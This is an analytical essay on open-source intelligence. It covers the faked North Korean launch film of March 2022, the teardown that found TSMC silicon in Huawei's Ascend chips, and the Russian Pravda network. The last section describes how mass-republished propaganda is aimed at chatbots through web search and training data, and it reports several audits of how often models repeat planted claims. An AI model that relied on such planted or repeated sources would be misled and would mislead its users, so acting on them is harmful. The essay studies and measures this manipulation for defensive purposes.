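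Colin Zwirko, an analyst at the website NK News, published his doubts that same day, and the Arms Control Association (2022) credits him with finding the discrepancies first. Jeffrey Lewis's team at the Middlebury Institute in California then examined the film.

### How analysts dated the film

Michael Duitsman, a member of Lewis's team, began with the shadows. To read a direction from a shadow, an analyst must know which way the camera is pointing. According to The World (2022), the team found exactly where the launch truck stood by matching the buildings, fields and damaged road surface in a drone shot with a satellite picture.

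At the launch site, shadows point roughly north-east at 2.34 p.m. on 24 March and west-north-west at 9.30 a.m. on 16 March, about 100 degrees apart. The morning shadow is also nearly twice as long. Duitsman found that the truck's shadow fitted a morning launch much better, and South Korean officials put the filming between 8 and 10 a.m., according to Bloomberg (2022). But the sun's path changes so little in eight days that an analyst can hardly tell one March morning from another by the shadows.

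Satellite images helped date the film. One from 16 March shows a black burn scar at the spot where the truck stands in the film. The scar does not rule out a second launch from the same spot on 24 March. However, Gizmodo (2022) reports that bunkers at a nearby artillery post appeared to have changed between the two launches, and the additions are missing from the film. This suggests the footage was shot before the change.

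The table lists these incongruities along with the other evidence in the dispute:

| Detail | What analysts compared it with | What it bears on | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows fall as they do in the morning | The sun's position at the time of the launch | Date of the film | Very strong against the afternoon of 24 March, but does not identify the day |
| The truck stands where a burn scar appeared on 16 March | Satellite picture from 16 March | Date of the film | Strong, especially with the shadows |
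| New bunkers are missing | Satellite pictures from different dates | Date of the film | Strong, if analysts dated the bunkers correctly |
| The sky is clear | Weather on 24 March, which was mostly cloudy | Date of the film | Moderate, because cloud can break |
| No burn scar from 24 March | Satellite picture from that day | Place of the second launch | Weak |
| The launch came eight days after a failure | The time engineers usually need to find a fault | Type of missile | Weak |
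| Acceleration and stage timing resemble the Hwasong-15's | The 2017 flight | Type of missile | Possibly strong, but outsiders could not check it |
| The missile flew higher and farther than in 2017 | The 2017 flight | Type of missile | Weak evidence for the Hwasong-17 |

Analysts can easily conclude too much from a missing scar. The World wrote that there was no evidence of any launch on 24 March, although South Korea and Japan had both tracked the missile. The UN Panel of Experts (2022), which monitored sanctions on North Korea, reproduced satellite pictures of the area, and most of those with times given were taken in the late morning. The launch was in the afternoon, so a picture taken on the morning of 24 March could not show its effects. Zwirko later pointed to what looked like fresh scars beside the old one, and the panel's coordinates for the two launches are only about 40 metres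 apart.

The evidence about the film is still very good. The panel also concluded that the broadcast contained footage of the failed launch on 16 March, and possibly other old material. Its agreement with Zwirko and Middlebury is not fully independent confirmation, because all three used the same film and similar pictures. But North Korea could not alter the sun's position or a foreign company's satellite archive, and anyone could repeat the comparison.

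### From the film to the missile

On 29 March South Korea's defence ministry told parliament that the missile was a Hwasong-15. Its arguments included the shadows and clear sky in the film and the short time since the failure, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea seems to have fired Hwasong-15 ICBM last week* (2022). But the shadows and the sky are both explained by the film being old. Once an analyst accepts that, further signs of old footage add no evidence about the missile.

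The old footage is still some evidence about which missile flew. In 38 North's *Revisiting the Hwasong-17/15 Controversy* (2022), Vann Van Diepen, a former US official who worked on nonproliferation, wrote that the faked film does not indicate which missile it was. This is slightly too strong. If North Korea launched a Hwasong-15 and wanted to call it a Hwasong-17, it needed footage from another launch. If it launched a Hwasong-17, it could have shown that launch, but might have preferred the earlier film because the camera angles were better.

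If there was a 20% chance that North Korea would use old footage after a genuine success, the likelihood ratio is 5 in favour of the Hwasong-15, which would raise a starting probability of 50% to 83%. If the chance was 50%, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises to 67%. These figures are invented, but the UN panel notes that North Korea had altered or falsified pictures of some earlier launches, so the chance was probably not tiny.

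The ministry's argument about timing is weaker. It thought eight days were too few to find out why the first missile had exploded, but Van Diepen pointed out that North Korea had not waited long after past failures. It retested its Hwasong-12 missile 11 days after one failure, 13 days after the next and 15 days after the third, when the test finally succeeded.

### Why height and distance did not identify the missile

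The missile's height and distance were not in doubt, since North Korea's figures of 6,248.5 km and 1,090 km were close to those from South Korea and Japan. In 2017 the Hwasong-15 had reached only about 4,475 km and flown 950 km, so the new record seemed to support the claim that a bigger missile had flown.

But radar measurements of a flight path show how fast the missile was going, which does not determine its size. If we ignore the air and the missile's sideways motion, the speed it needs at the Earth's surface to reach height h is

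v = √(2GMh / (R(R + h)))

where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the Earth's mass and radius. This gives about 7.2 km per second for the 2017 flight and 7.9 for the 2022 flight, a difference of roughly 0.7 km per second.

A rocket can gain that much speed by carrying less. The speed a stage adds is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its full mass divided by its empty mass, with the payload counted in both. Imagine a second stage that carries 14 tonnes of fuel, weighs 2 tonnes when empty, and has an exhaust speed of 3 km per second:

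| Payload | Full mass / empty mass | Speed the stage adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 17 / 3 | 5.2 km per second |
| 200 kg | 16.2 / 2.2 | 6.0 km per second |

Removing 800 kg of payload adds about 0.8 km per second to the missile's speed, slightly more than the difference between the flights. The masses are invented, but Van Diepen cites a source who estimated that a Hwasong-15 would have needed to shed about that much payload. North Korea could instead have improved the engines, or combined better engines with a smaller payload reduction.

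More detailed measurements could have made it easier to tell which missile flew. *S.Korea says N.Korea staged 'largest ICBM' fakery to recover from failed test* (Shin and Smith, 2022) reports that the ministry found the missile's acceleration, burn time and stage separation similar to those of the Hwasong-15. The Hwasong-17 has four main engine chambers and the Hwasong-15 has two, so they might well accelerate differently. But the news accounts gave no figures for outsiders to examine. Van Diepen also doubted that South Korea or Japan could identify the missile without American data.

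### What Washington and Tokyo concluded

A South Korean official told reporters anonymously that American officials agreed with Seoul. In public, the Pentagon called the missile a "probable ICBM" and said it was still analysing the test. Van Diepen thought the US government almost certainly knew which missile it was and would have wanted to expose a ruse, as it had on 10 March. Washington's silence is therefore weak evidence that the missile really was a Hwasong-17. But he also quoted an American source who said Washington was unlikely to publish its findings because Seoul and Tokyo disagreed.

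Japan continued to describe the missile as a new type. The Diplomat's *Did North Korea Really Fake an ICBM Test in March?* (2023) takes this to mean a Hwasong-17, but Van Diepen notes that Japanese officials had not used that name. A heavily modified Hwasong-15 might also count as new, so Japan's position conflicts less directly with South Korea's than it appears.

The UN panel's report was also inconsistent. In the main text, the panel called North Korea's claim false and the missile "likely an upgraded Hwasong-15", but it expressed some doubt in a footnote. According to an annex, the governments that supplied information thought the missile could be either a Hwasong-15 or the model North Korea claimed it was.

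### The dissenters and the later launches

Tay Jeong, a sociologist writing in The Diplomat, accepted that the film had suspicious features but thought the claim about the missile was largely unsubstantiated. He argued that analysts had studied sunlight and burn marks without asking whether the supposed deception made sense. The Hwasong-15 had flown only once, more than four years earlier, so it was not a safe choice. Flying it nearly empty would waste an expensive test, and presenting an old missile's flight as a triumph could damage the engineers' morale. Jeong thought a stereotype of North Korea as a habitual faker had made the accusation too easy to believe. Heuer described this error of explaining a foreign government's behaviour by its character.

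Van Diepen raised similar questions. If Kim wanted to reassure people in Pyongyang who had seen the explosion, he could have broadcast the old film without launching anything, because they had no way to refute it. North Korea also had good reason to expect that American intelligence would recognise the missile. Despite these reasonable objections, Van Diepen still considered a ruse plausible. Arguments from motive did little to settle the question, because Seoul could offer a motive for faking the test and the dissenters could offer motives against it.

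Later launches gave the dissenters better evidence. On 18 November 2022 North Korea launched a Hwasong-17 to an altitude of about 6,000 km, and its flight closely resembled the one in March. 38 North's *North Korea Showcases Two Types of ICBMs In November 2022 Tests* (2022) says this "adds weight to (but does not prove)" North Korea's claim about March. Jeong thought the November launch made the claim likely.

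The similarity between the March and November flights is weaker evidence for a Hwasong-17 in March than it first seems, because North Korea would also have tried to make a fake fly like one. Some governments told the UN panel that North Korea had probably modified a Hwasong-15 to imitate the bigger missile's flight. Suppose the November flight had an 80% chance of resembling the March one if both missiles were Hwasong-17s, and a 40% chance if the March missile was a disguised Hwasong-15. The similarity would then reduce the earlier estimates of the probability that the March missile was a Hwasong-15 from 83% to 71% and from 67% to 50%. The November missile also differed from the one shown in the film, with a shorter first stage and other changes.

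A different launch that month slightly supports Seoul's account. On 3 November North Korea fired what appeared to be a modified Hwasong-15, which failed during its second stage. The launch suggests that engineers were altering the older missile in 2022, but it doesn't show that they had done so by March or that the changes would have let it reach 6,200 km.

When another Hwasong-17 flew in March 2023, 38 North's *March 16 HS-17 ICBM Launch Highlights Deployment and Political Messages* (2023) counted it as the second or third success, depending on whether the missile flown a year earlier was also a Hwasong-17. The UN Panel of Experts continued to call the 2022 claim false, and *Hwasong-15 (KN-22)*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the 2022 flight as a likely Hwasong-15 test. The public evidence perhaps makes a Hwasong-15 somewhat more likely than not, but being confident would require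 the better sensor data that some governments have.

### What the method needed and what it left open

Analysts could date the film because it showed a launcher on an identifiable road, with fields and buildings around it. They had satellite pictures of the same road from different days, and they could use the sun as a reference that the film-makers did not control. A close-up of the missile against an empty sky would have been much harder to date. John Lauder, a former director of the CIA's nonproliferation centre, warned that North Korea might learn from the exposure and reveal less next time.

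The same comparison could show that a company's film of a new data centre was shot at an older site, or before the building was finished. It would not work on a film of server racks in a windowless room.

The false film also contained true information, which an analyst who discarded the film as propaganda would have missed. Open Nuclear Network used the film to estimate the missile's length at just over 26 metres and to find that the truck had travelled only about 1,100 metres to the launch site. The UN panel used the footage to identify a nearby complex as a place where North Korea stored intercontinental missiles.

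None of this established what the missile that flew on 24 March could do. The Hwasong-15 and Hwasong-17 could both already reach the United States, so the important question was how much they could carry that far, and the payload on that flight is unknown. A Hwasong-15 carrying almost no payload would have added little to the threat, whereas a Hwasong-17 carrying a heavy one would have been a real advance. Even that would not have shown that North Korea could release several warheads and guide each to its own target.

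## Huawei's AI processors and the teardown that traced their origin

Analysts could check North Korea's film because it showed a real place outdoors. A chip is harder to check because its casing may not show which factory made the silicon inside. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights bought a Huawei AI card, ground down its processor and found silicon from TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the world's largest contract chipmaker. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020.

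Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, released its Ascend 910 AI processor in 2019, four months after Washington put the company on a trade blacklist, according to The Korea Times (2024). TSMC made chips for the Ascend line until the trade rules changed. According to heise online's *Surprise*, observers assumed that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made the next version, the Ascend 910B of 2022. If they were right, the 910B was evidence that China could make AI processors without foreign factories. Huawei published no documentation for the chip, so the assumption rested mostly on what outsiders thought the rules allowed.

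### From the teardown to the blacklist

Asia Times dates TechInsights' report to 9 October 2024. According to The Straits Times' *US alerted by TSMC of possible use of its chip by Huawei* (2024), TechInsights told TSMC about the chip before publishing, which prompted TSMC to notify the US government. Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) carries an account more favorable to TSMC, which a Taiwanese official gave to AFP. In this account, TSMC discovered on 11 October that chips it had made for a "specific customer" had reached Huawei, stopped supplying that customer, and alerted the US and Taiwanese governments. The two accounts are compatible, but only the first explains what prompted TSMC to investigate.

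TSMC did not tell Taiwan's economic ministry who the customer was. On 26 October two unnamed people identified it as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that shares a co-founder with Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines. They told Freifeld and Potkin that Sophgo had ordered chips matching the one in the 910B (*TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*). The reporters could not determine how the chip had reached Huawei's product.

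Sophgo replied that it had "never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" (Sun, 2024, *Sophgo Responds to U.S. Chip Export Restrictions, Denies Business Ties with Huawei*). Huawei said it had produced nothing through TSMC since the 2020 rules and denied ever launching the 910B. TSMC said it had shipped nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020.

In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China advanced chips that could be used for AI, according to Reuters (2025). In January 2025 the department blacklisted Sophgo and 15 other companies, several of which had similar names. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) lists official grounds including sales to Chinese public security bodies and a "risk of diversion to Huawei". That wording does not establish that Sophgo diverted anything. The bureau's press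 release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025), went further and described the companies as acting "at the behest of Beijing", but gave no evidence for this.

### Why the chip outweighed the paperwork

TSMC's statement could be true even if Huawei's processors contained its chips, because TSMC had shipped them to another company. Huawei's statement could be true on a narrow reading, if another company placed the order. TSMC's sales records would show no sales to Huawei whether or not one of its customers was a front, a company buying for a hidden customer. These statements and records had a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning they were about equally likely with or without a front. Only Sophgo's statement directly contradicts the reported route, because it also denies indirect dealings.

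A chip's physical features are much harder to fake than a document, which records only what somebody declared. Features such as transistor spacing and wiring structure differ between manufacturers even when their processes belong to the same generation, so faking them would require reproducing another company's manufacturing process. Huawei also had no reason to fake signs of TSMC manufacture, because it claimed not to need TSMC, and a TSMC chip inside its own product was evidence against its interest.

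At first the find had three possible explanations, which heise online listed:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei used chips it had stockpiled before the 2020 cut-off | In late 2023 it launched a laptop with a processor that TSMC had made in 2020 | A later order by another customer matched the chip |
| SMIC had copied TSMC's process very closely | SMIC had already copied an earlier TSMC process | TechInsights had been able to recognise SMIC's work in a Huawei phone |
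| TSMC made the chip after 2020, directly or through a third party | The matching order, and TSMC's decision to cut off the customer | TSMC might have been expected to notice what it was making |

The matching order was important because a laboratory can make mistakes. To use invented figures, suppose an analyst thought there was a 5% chance that TSMC had made the chip after 2020. Suppose also that TechInsights would report TSMC silicon 95% of the time if TSMC had made the chip, and 2% of the time otherwise. The report then raises the probability to about 71%. If a customer's order would match the chip half the time when TSMC had made it, and 1% of the time when it had not, the match raises the probability to over 99%. TSMC knew which order to look for because of the teardown, but the teardown and the order book were separate sources of evidence, and neither would have been as convincing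 alone.

Physical inspection had also suggested that SMIC made the 910B. A hardware enthusiast known as Kurnalsalts published photographs of the silicon in the 910B and its TSMC-made predecessor, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* treated the differences between them as consistent with a chip from SMIC. But a redesigned chip looks different even if the manufacturer stays the same. Photographs of the layout mostly show design choices, and identifying the factory takes finer measurements. Huawei may also have used silicon from both manufacturers, in which case inspectors examining different cards could correctly identify different sources.

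TechInsights sells its detailed findings to subscribers. Its public notice, TechInsights (2025), confirms only that it analysed the 910B and later the more powerful 910C, so the public relies on press reports for what it found. TSMC's response to the second teardown makes up for much of the missing detail. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC said the 910C contained the same chip that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, "and not with a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology". A company facing a large penalty would be unlikely to accept that its chip was there if it had grounds to dispute it.

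### How a manufacturer could fail to notice

heise online thought that no front company could order such a chip without TSMC realising what it was. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), officials explain how a customer might manage it. Since 2023 they had told manufacturers to be suspicious of chips that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. A chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the legal performance limit. A customer could also take an apparently permissible piece of silicon to another company, which would package it into a more powerful processor. Contracts sometimes stopped the manufacturer from examining the design file, and the file did not always reveal the chip's performance anyway.

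This explains how a manufacturer might fail to notice, but it does not establish that TSMC did. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made this chip for any company headquartered in China, because the design was plainly for AI.

Officials responded by relying less on customers' declarations and more on manufacturers' measurements. Under the January 2025 rule, manufacturers must presume that advanced chips need a licence. They can overcome the presumption if they package the chip themselves outside the restricted countries and count its transistors, or if an approved packaging company does so. They can also accept a declaration from an approved designer, which is still a document but comes from a company that officials have vetted.

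### Proven, alleged and denied

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more, citing two unnamed people and noting that the government had taken no public action. Notebookcheck later wrote that TSMC had already been fined $1 billion. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican congressman who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote of the Commerce Department "holding TSMC accountable" (House Select Committee on China, 2025), but in an August 2026 letter he still called the penalty "potential" (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Writers seem to have turned a possible fine into an actual one as they repeated the story.

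| Claim | Status in late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 910B and 910C contained silicon from TSMC | Proven for the processors that TechInsights opened | Two teardowns and TSMC's own response |
| Sophgo ordered the matching chip | Credibly reported | Unnamed people who spoke to Reuters |
| Sophgo was a front for Huawei | Alleged by Moolenaar; Sophgo denies any dealings | No published ruling; the blacklisting cites a risk |
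| Beijing directed Sophgo | Alleged by US officials | No published evidence |
| TSMC knowingly supplied Huawei | Not shown; TSMC says it obeys the law | An investigation with no announced result |
| TSMC has paid a $1 billion penalty | Unsupported | Moolenaar's letter contradicts it |

### How many chips reached Huawei

The teardown proved where some of Huawei's silicon came from, but not how much there was. Some estimates of the quantity count dies, some count processors, and others measure total computing power. A die is a single piece of silicon. The 910B processor contains one main computing die, and the 910C contains two.

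The most detailed figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* gives a lower count from CSIS, which relied on unnamed government officials. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports production plans that unnamed sources described to Bloomberg. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, gave Congress an estimate in June 2025. The research institute Epoch AI has compared Huawei with Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips.

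| Source | Estimate | Method | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 2.9 million TSMC dies | Its own industry data | Sells research on the chip industry |
| Heim | Nearly 3 million TSMC dies | Counts chips matching Sophgo's design | Works at a think tank that advises the US government |
| CSIS | More than 2 million TSMC dies | Unnamed government officials | The officials may want stricter controls |
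| House Select Committee on China | Millions of TSMC dies | Cites SemiAnalysis | Campaigns for stricter controls |
| SemiAnalysis | 507,000 processors in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025 | Shipment data and a forecast, including TSMC dies | As above |
| Bloomberg's sources | 600,000 910Cs in 2026, about double the 2025 figure | Knowledge of Huawei's plans | May want to reassure customers |
| Kessler | At most 200,000 Ascend processors in 2025 | Commerce Department assessment | Low output suggests that the controls work |
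| Epoch AI | Under 4% of Nvidia's computing output in 2026 | Combines chip numbers with performance | No obvious commercial stake |

The first four rows are not all independent estimates. The committee took its figure from SemiAnalysis, and Heim's is so close to it that the two may share data. The committee also cites SemiAnalysis for the value of Sophgo's orders, roughly $500 million, or about $170 a die. That seems consistent with the reported $1 billion penalty, because the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. But the match may not be evidence for the $500 million figure, since anyone who had heard about the penalty could have halved it.

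Bloomberg's sources imply that Huawei would make about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, whereas SemiAnalysis expected 653,000. Kessler's figure is even lower than Bloomberg's. He may have been counting only what Chinese factories could make, while SemiAnalysis included processors that Huawei built from stockpiled TSMC dies. If so, his figure and SemiAnalysis's could both be right despite seeming to conflict, but otherwise at least one is badly wrong.

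### What the stockpile changed in the forecasts

After the teardown, an analyst could no longer infer from Huawei's shipment of 500,000 processors that SMIC had made the silicon. If the 2024 shipments were all 910Bs, they needed about 0.5 million dies. In 2025, 653,000 910Cs needed 1.3 million, and the other 152,000 processors needed perhaps 0.15 million. The total of about 2 million is well below the 2.9 million dies that SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei had stockpiled, so Huawei could have shipped every processor in those two years without any dies from SMIC. SemiAnalysis thinks that SMIC did make some, but an analyst cannot tell how many from the shipment totals.

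The finding therefore raised estimates of Huawei's supply of good dies in 2024 above what SMIC's factories could have made, but lowered expectations for its supply after the stockpile ran out. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports that SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out within nine months. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including 1.2 million for 600,000 910Cs. Without the stockpile, Huawei depends on SMIC to make them.

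Huawei's output also depends on memory. Notebookcheck reports that the 910C contained older high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI considers memory the main limit on Huawei's output and does not expect Chinese suppliers to remove that limit soon enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Forecasters who looked only at factories making computing dies would have missed this limit.

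Supporters and critics of US export controls can both use these facts. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that argues for keeping the controls, says the rules force all Chinese production of AI chips into factories in China. That is their aim, but Sophgo's orders suggest that they failed in 2023 and 2024. Yet if Huawei needed millions of smuggled dies, Chinese factories were probably not meeting its needs. Moolenaar used this argument in December 2025 to oppose the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. This gave him a reason to emphasise the size of the stockpile, just as a company that wants to sell chips to China has a reason to emphasise how well Huawei can manage without them.

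More teardowns would help to settle how much SMIC contributes. The two published so far are weak evidence of the proportion, because if only half of Huawei's dies came from TSMC, two processors picked at random would both contain TSMC dies a quarter of the time. With ten processors, the chance of finding only TSMC dies would fall to about 1 in 1,000. The buyer would need to choose cards from different dates and sellers, since one shipment may come from a single batch. If cards that Huawei built in late 2026 still contained TSMC dies, the stockpile was probably larger than SemiAnalysis thought, SMIC was producing less than planned, or Huawei had found another front company.

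## Propaganda sites written for machines to read

Most open-source work starts with text, and analysts increasingly use language models to find and summarise it. A model's summary can cite several outlets as confirming a claim when one operator runs them all, leaving the analyst with a single source without knowing it. *Russia’s Pravda Network* (Asllani, 2025) lists open-source intelligence among the things that a large group of Russian propaganda sites could compromise.

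### How one text becomes many sources

The French agency VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network, named after the Russian word for truth, in February 2024 as a coordinated system of more than 190 sites, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model. In *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, counted 28 new subdomains in five weeks and found articles in languages as small as Welsh and Basque.

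The network mainly republishes Russian state media and pro-Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram, according to *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro-Russia Pravda network*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that Katharina Bews, a journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, analysed the network's German site and found that Telegram channels made up 80% of its sources. One Telegram post can therefore appear in many languages, on sites whose names suggest different countries.

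NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites and sells the ratings, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 a day. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) adds that the network published about 18,000 articles on each of its false claims. That figure appears to be the year's output divided by the 207 false claims NewsGuard had identified, a calculation that works only if every article repeated one of them.

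NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) argues that the sites are meant for chatbots rather than people. It quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions, are stronger evidence of intent. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes plans for copies of Wikipedia, 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. These are the agency's plans, however, and DFRLab and VIGINUM linked the Pravda sites to an IT company in Crimea. A contractor with quotas to meet also has a reason to exaggerate its success, so the plans are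 poor evidence that the method works.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

In March 2025 Sadeghi and Blachez published an audit of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT and Grok. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, they used 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. They put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question and as a request from someone trying to spread it, which produced 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of the answers. All ten did so at least once, and seven cited Pravda pages.

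Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a similar test about seven weeks later. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, and collected 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard. Three were about well-known Russian claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The other five were about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

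Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually without endorsing its content. None of the 96 answers about well-known claims cited Pravda. All 34 that did were among the 320 answers to the other ten questions, and Copilot gave 28 of them, citing Pravda in 35% of its answers to those questions. Gemini never cited Pravda but gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, so an audit that only counted links to Pravda would have missed most of the false answers.

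Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web on such a subject finds mainly the sites that invented the story. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring rules, and for counting some answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

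The audits also differed in their mix of questions. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a propagandist, and few analysts ask a chatbot to write propaganda. Publicity may also have affected the results, because once a report names a false claim, fact-checkers write about it and fill the data void. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) put two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested to ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots rejected them and linked to fact-checkers. Riddle Russia argues that the two audits are compatible, since propaganda does best on obscure subjects until they attract attention.

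Later tests have continued to find different rates. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a Russian group under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported the claims and another 31% used them without mentioning their origin. InternetUA took its article from another Ukrainian site, which credited The Observer, so a model that retrieved all three articles would have found only one study.

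The highest repetition rate comes from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) in October 2026. GDI deliberately chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Those figures include answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

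| Test | Questions | What the testers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | Repeats the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, some broad and some narrow | Confirms the claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, late 2025 | 30 prompts on Russian false claims | Repeats the claim | 20% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned group | Supports the claim | About 17% |
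| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | Repeats the claim, even with a warning | About 70% |
| GDI, same answers | The same | Presents the claim as true | About 20% and 34% |

No single row gives the rate at which chatbots repeat planted claims, and the table cannot show whether the problem is growing. It does suggest that the risk is greatest with obscure questions. Alyukov and colleagues think that ordinary users rarely ask these, which is reassuring for the public but less so for someone monitoring AI development. For example, few people outside a company may have written about how many chips its new data centre holds, so a model might find only the company's own account.

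### What reached the training data

Planted text can influence a model through a live web search or through its training data. A developer can block a site from search results but cannot easily remove what a model has already learned. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. It found 37 English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

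The increase is striking, but each release of the archive holds roughly two billion pages, and developers filter them before training. To test what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had memorised, DFRLab gave it the openings of known articles and let it continue them. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American laboratories in Ukraine. It reproduced no articles from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. DFRLab could not run the test on Pravda's articles because most of them appeared after the model's training data ended. The test therefore provides good support for DFRLab's statement that propaganda has already compromised training data in the case of RT, but the statement remains unproven for Pravda.

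The model also completed, almost verbatim, a press release for a documentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. A company that wants to exaggerate its computing power could reach the same archives by paying to place a press release on enough websites, without needing a network of fake newspapers.

### Counting texts instead of origins

A simple consistency check counts how many sources agree, and Pravda's copying defeats it as Curveball's 100 reports did. Language models have a similar weakness. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting facts about an invented person, place or organisation, one from a government body and one from a social media user. Most models preferred the government's version, but they switched to the social media user's version when it appeared twice under the same name. When a single copy was attributed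 to two users instead, the models mostly kept to the government's version, so repeating the text mattered much more than the number of people behind it.

In contrast, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, planted false pages in the search results of a model that recommended products and services, and found that repeating one source made little difference, while adding sources that seemed distinct misled the model much more often. The disagreement may come from the task or from the choice of model, since Chen and colleagues ran that comparison on only one model. Pravda could exploit either weakness, since it repeats the same text under many site names.

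An analyst can avoid counting copies as separate sources by tracing pages to their origin first. Software can find copied text by listing every run of five consecutive words in each article and checking how many runs two articles share. A 300-word article has 296 runs. If two such articles share 250, they contain 296 + 296 − 250 = 342 different runs together, and the overlap is 250/342, or 73%. If two reporters independently quoted the same 25-word sentence, their 300-word articles would share only 21 runs, an overlap of about 4%.

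Text comparison fails when someone translates the articles or has a language model rewrite them. The analyst then has to rely on shared mistakes and on finding out who supplies the sites. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* describes a public dashboard that shows which outlets and Telegram channels the articles cite. One of the main suppliers was a disinformation network with more than fifty channels.

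A common origin does not make a story false, since hundreds of newspapers may print the same accurate Reuters report.

In GDI's test, Claude Sonnet 5 traced its sources well when asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It replied that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the Russian defence ministry, and that it could not find independent verification. Mistral Large, asked the same question eight times, gave answers ranging from an unqualified yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

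GDI took the lack of other coverage as a sign that Russia had not captured the village. That inference is reasonable for a front line that many independent observers map every day, but it would be poor for a data centre, because a real one might attract no coverage either.

### Incongruities a model misses

A person who opens a Pravda site can notice several incongruities of the kind Whaley looked for. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* reports that the group's researchers had found the sites so hard for people to use that they suspected the sites were meant for machines. It is also odd for a news service to publish in Welsh but seem indifferent to its readers. A model that receives only the text of one article cannot detect this mismatch because it lacks the wider view that Jones recommended.

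Models can also overlook contradictions in what they do read. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that no model could know the answers from its training. They asked 587 questions with and without one plausible false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% with the false article, even though truthful articles contradicting it were available and the model could search without limit. The models seldom searched further when sources conflicted, and they stayed confident when they were wrong.

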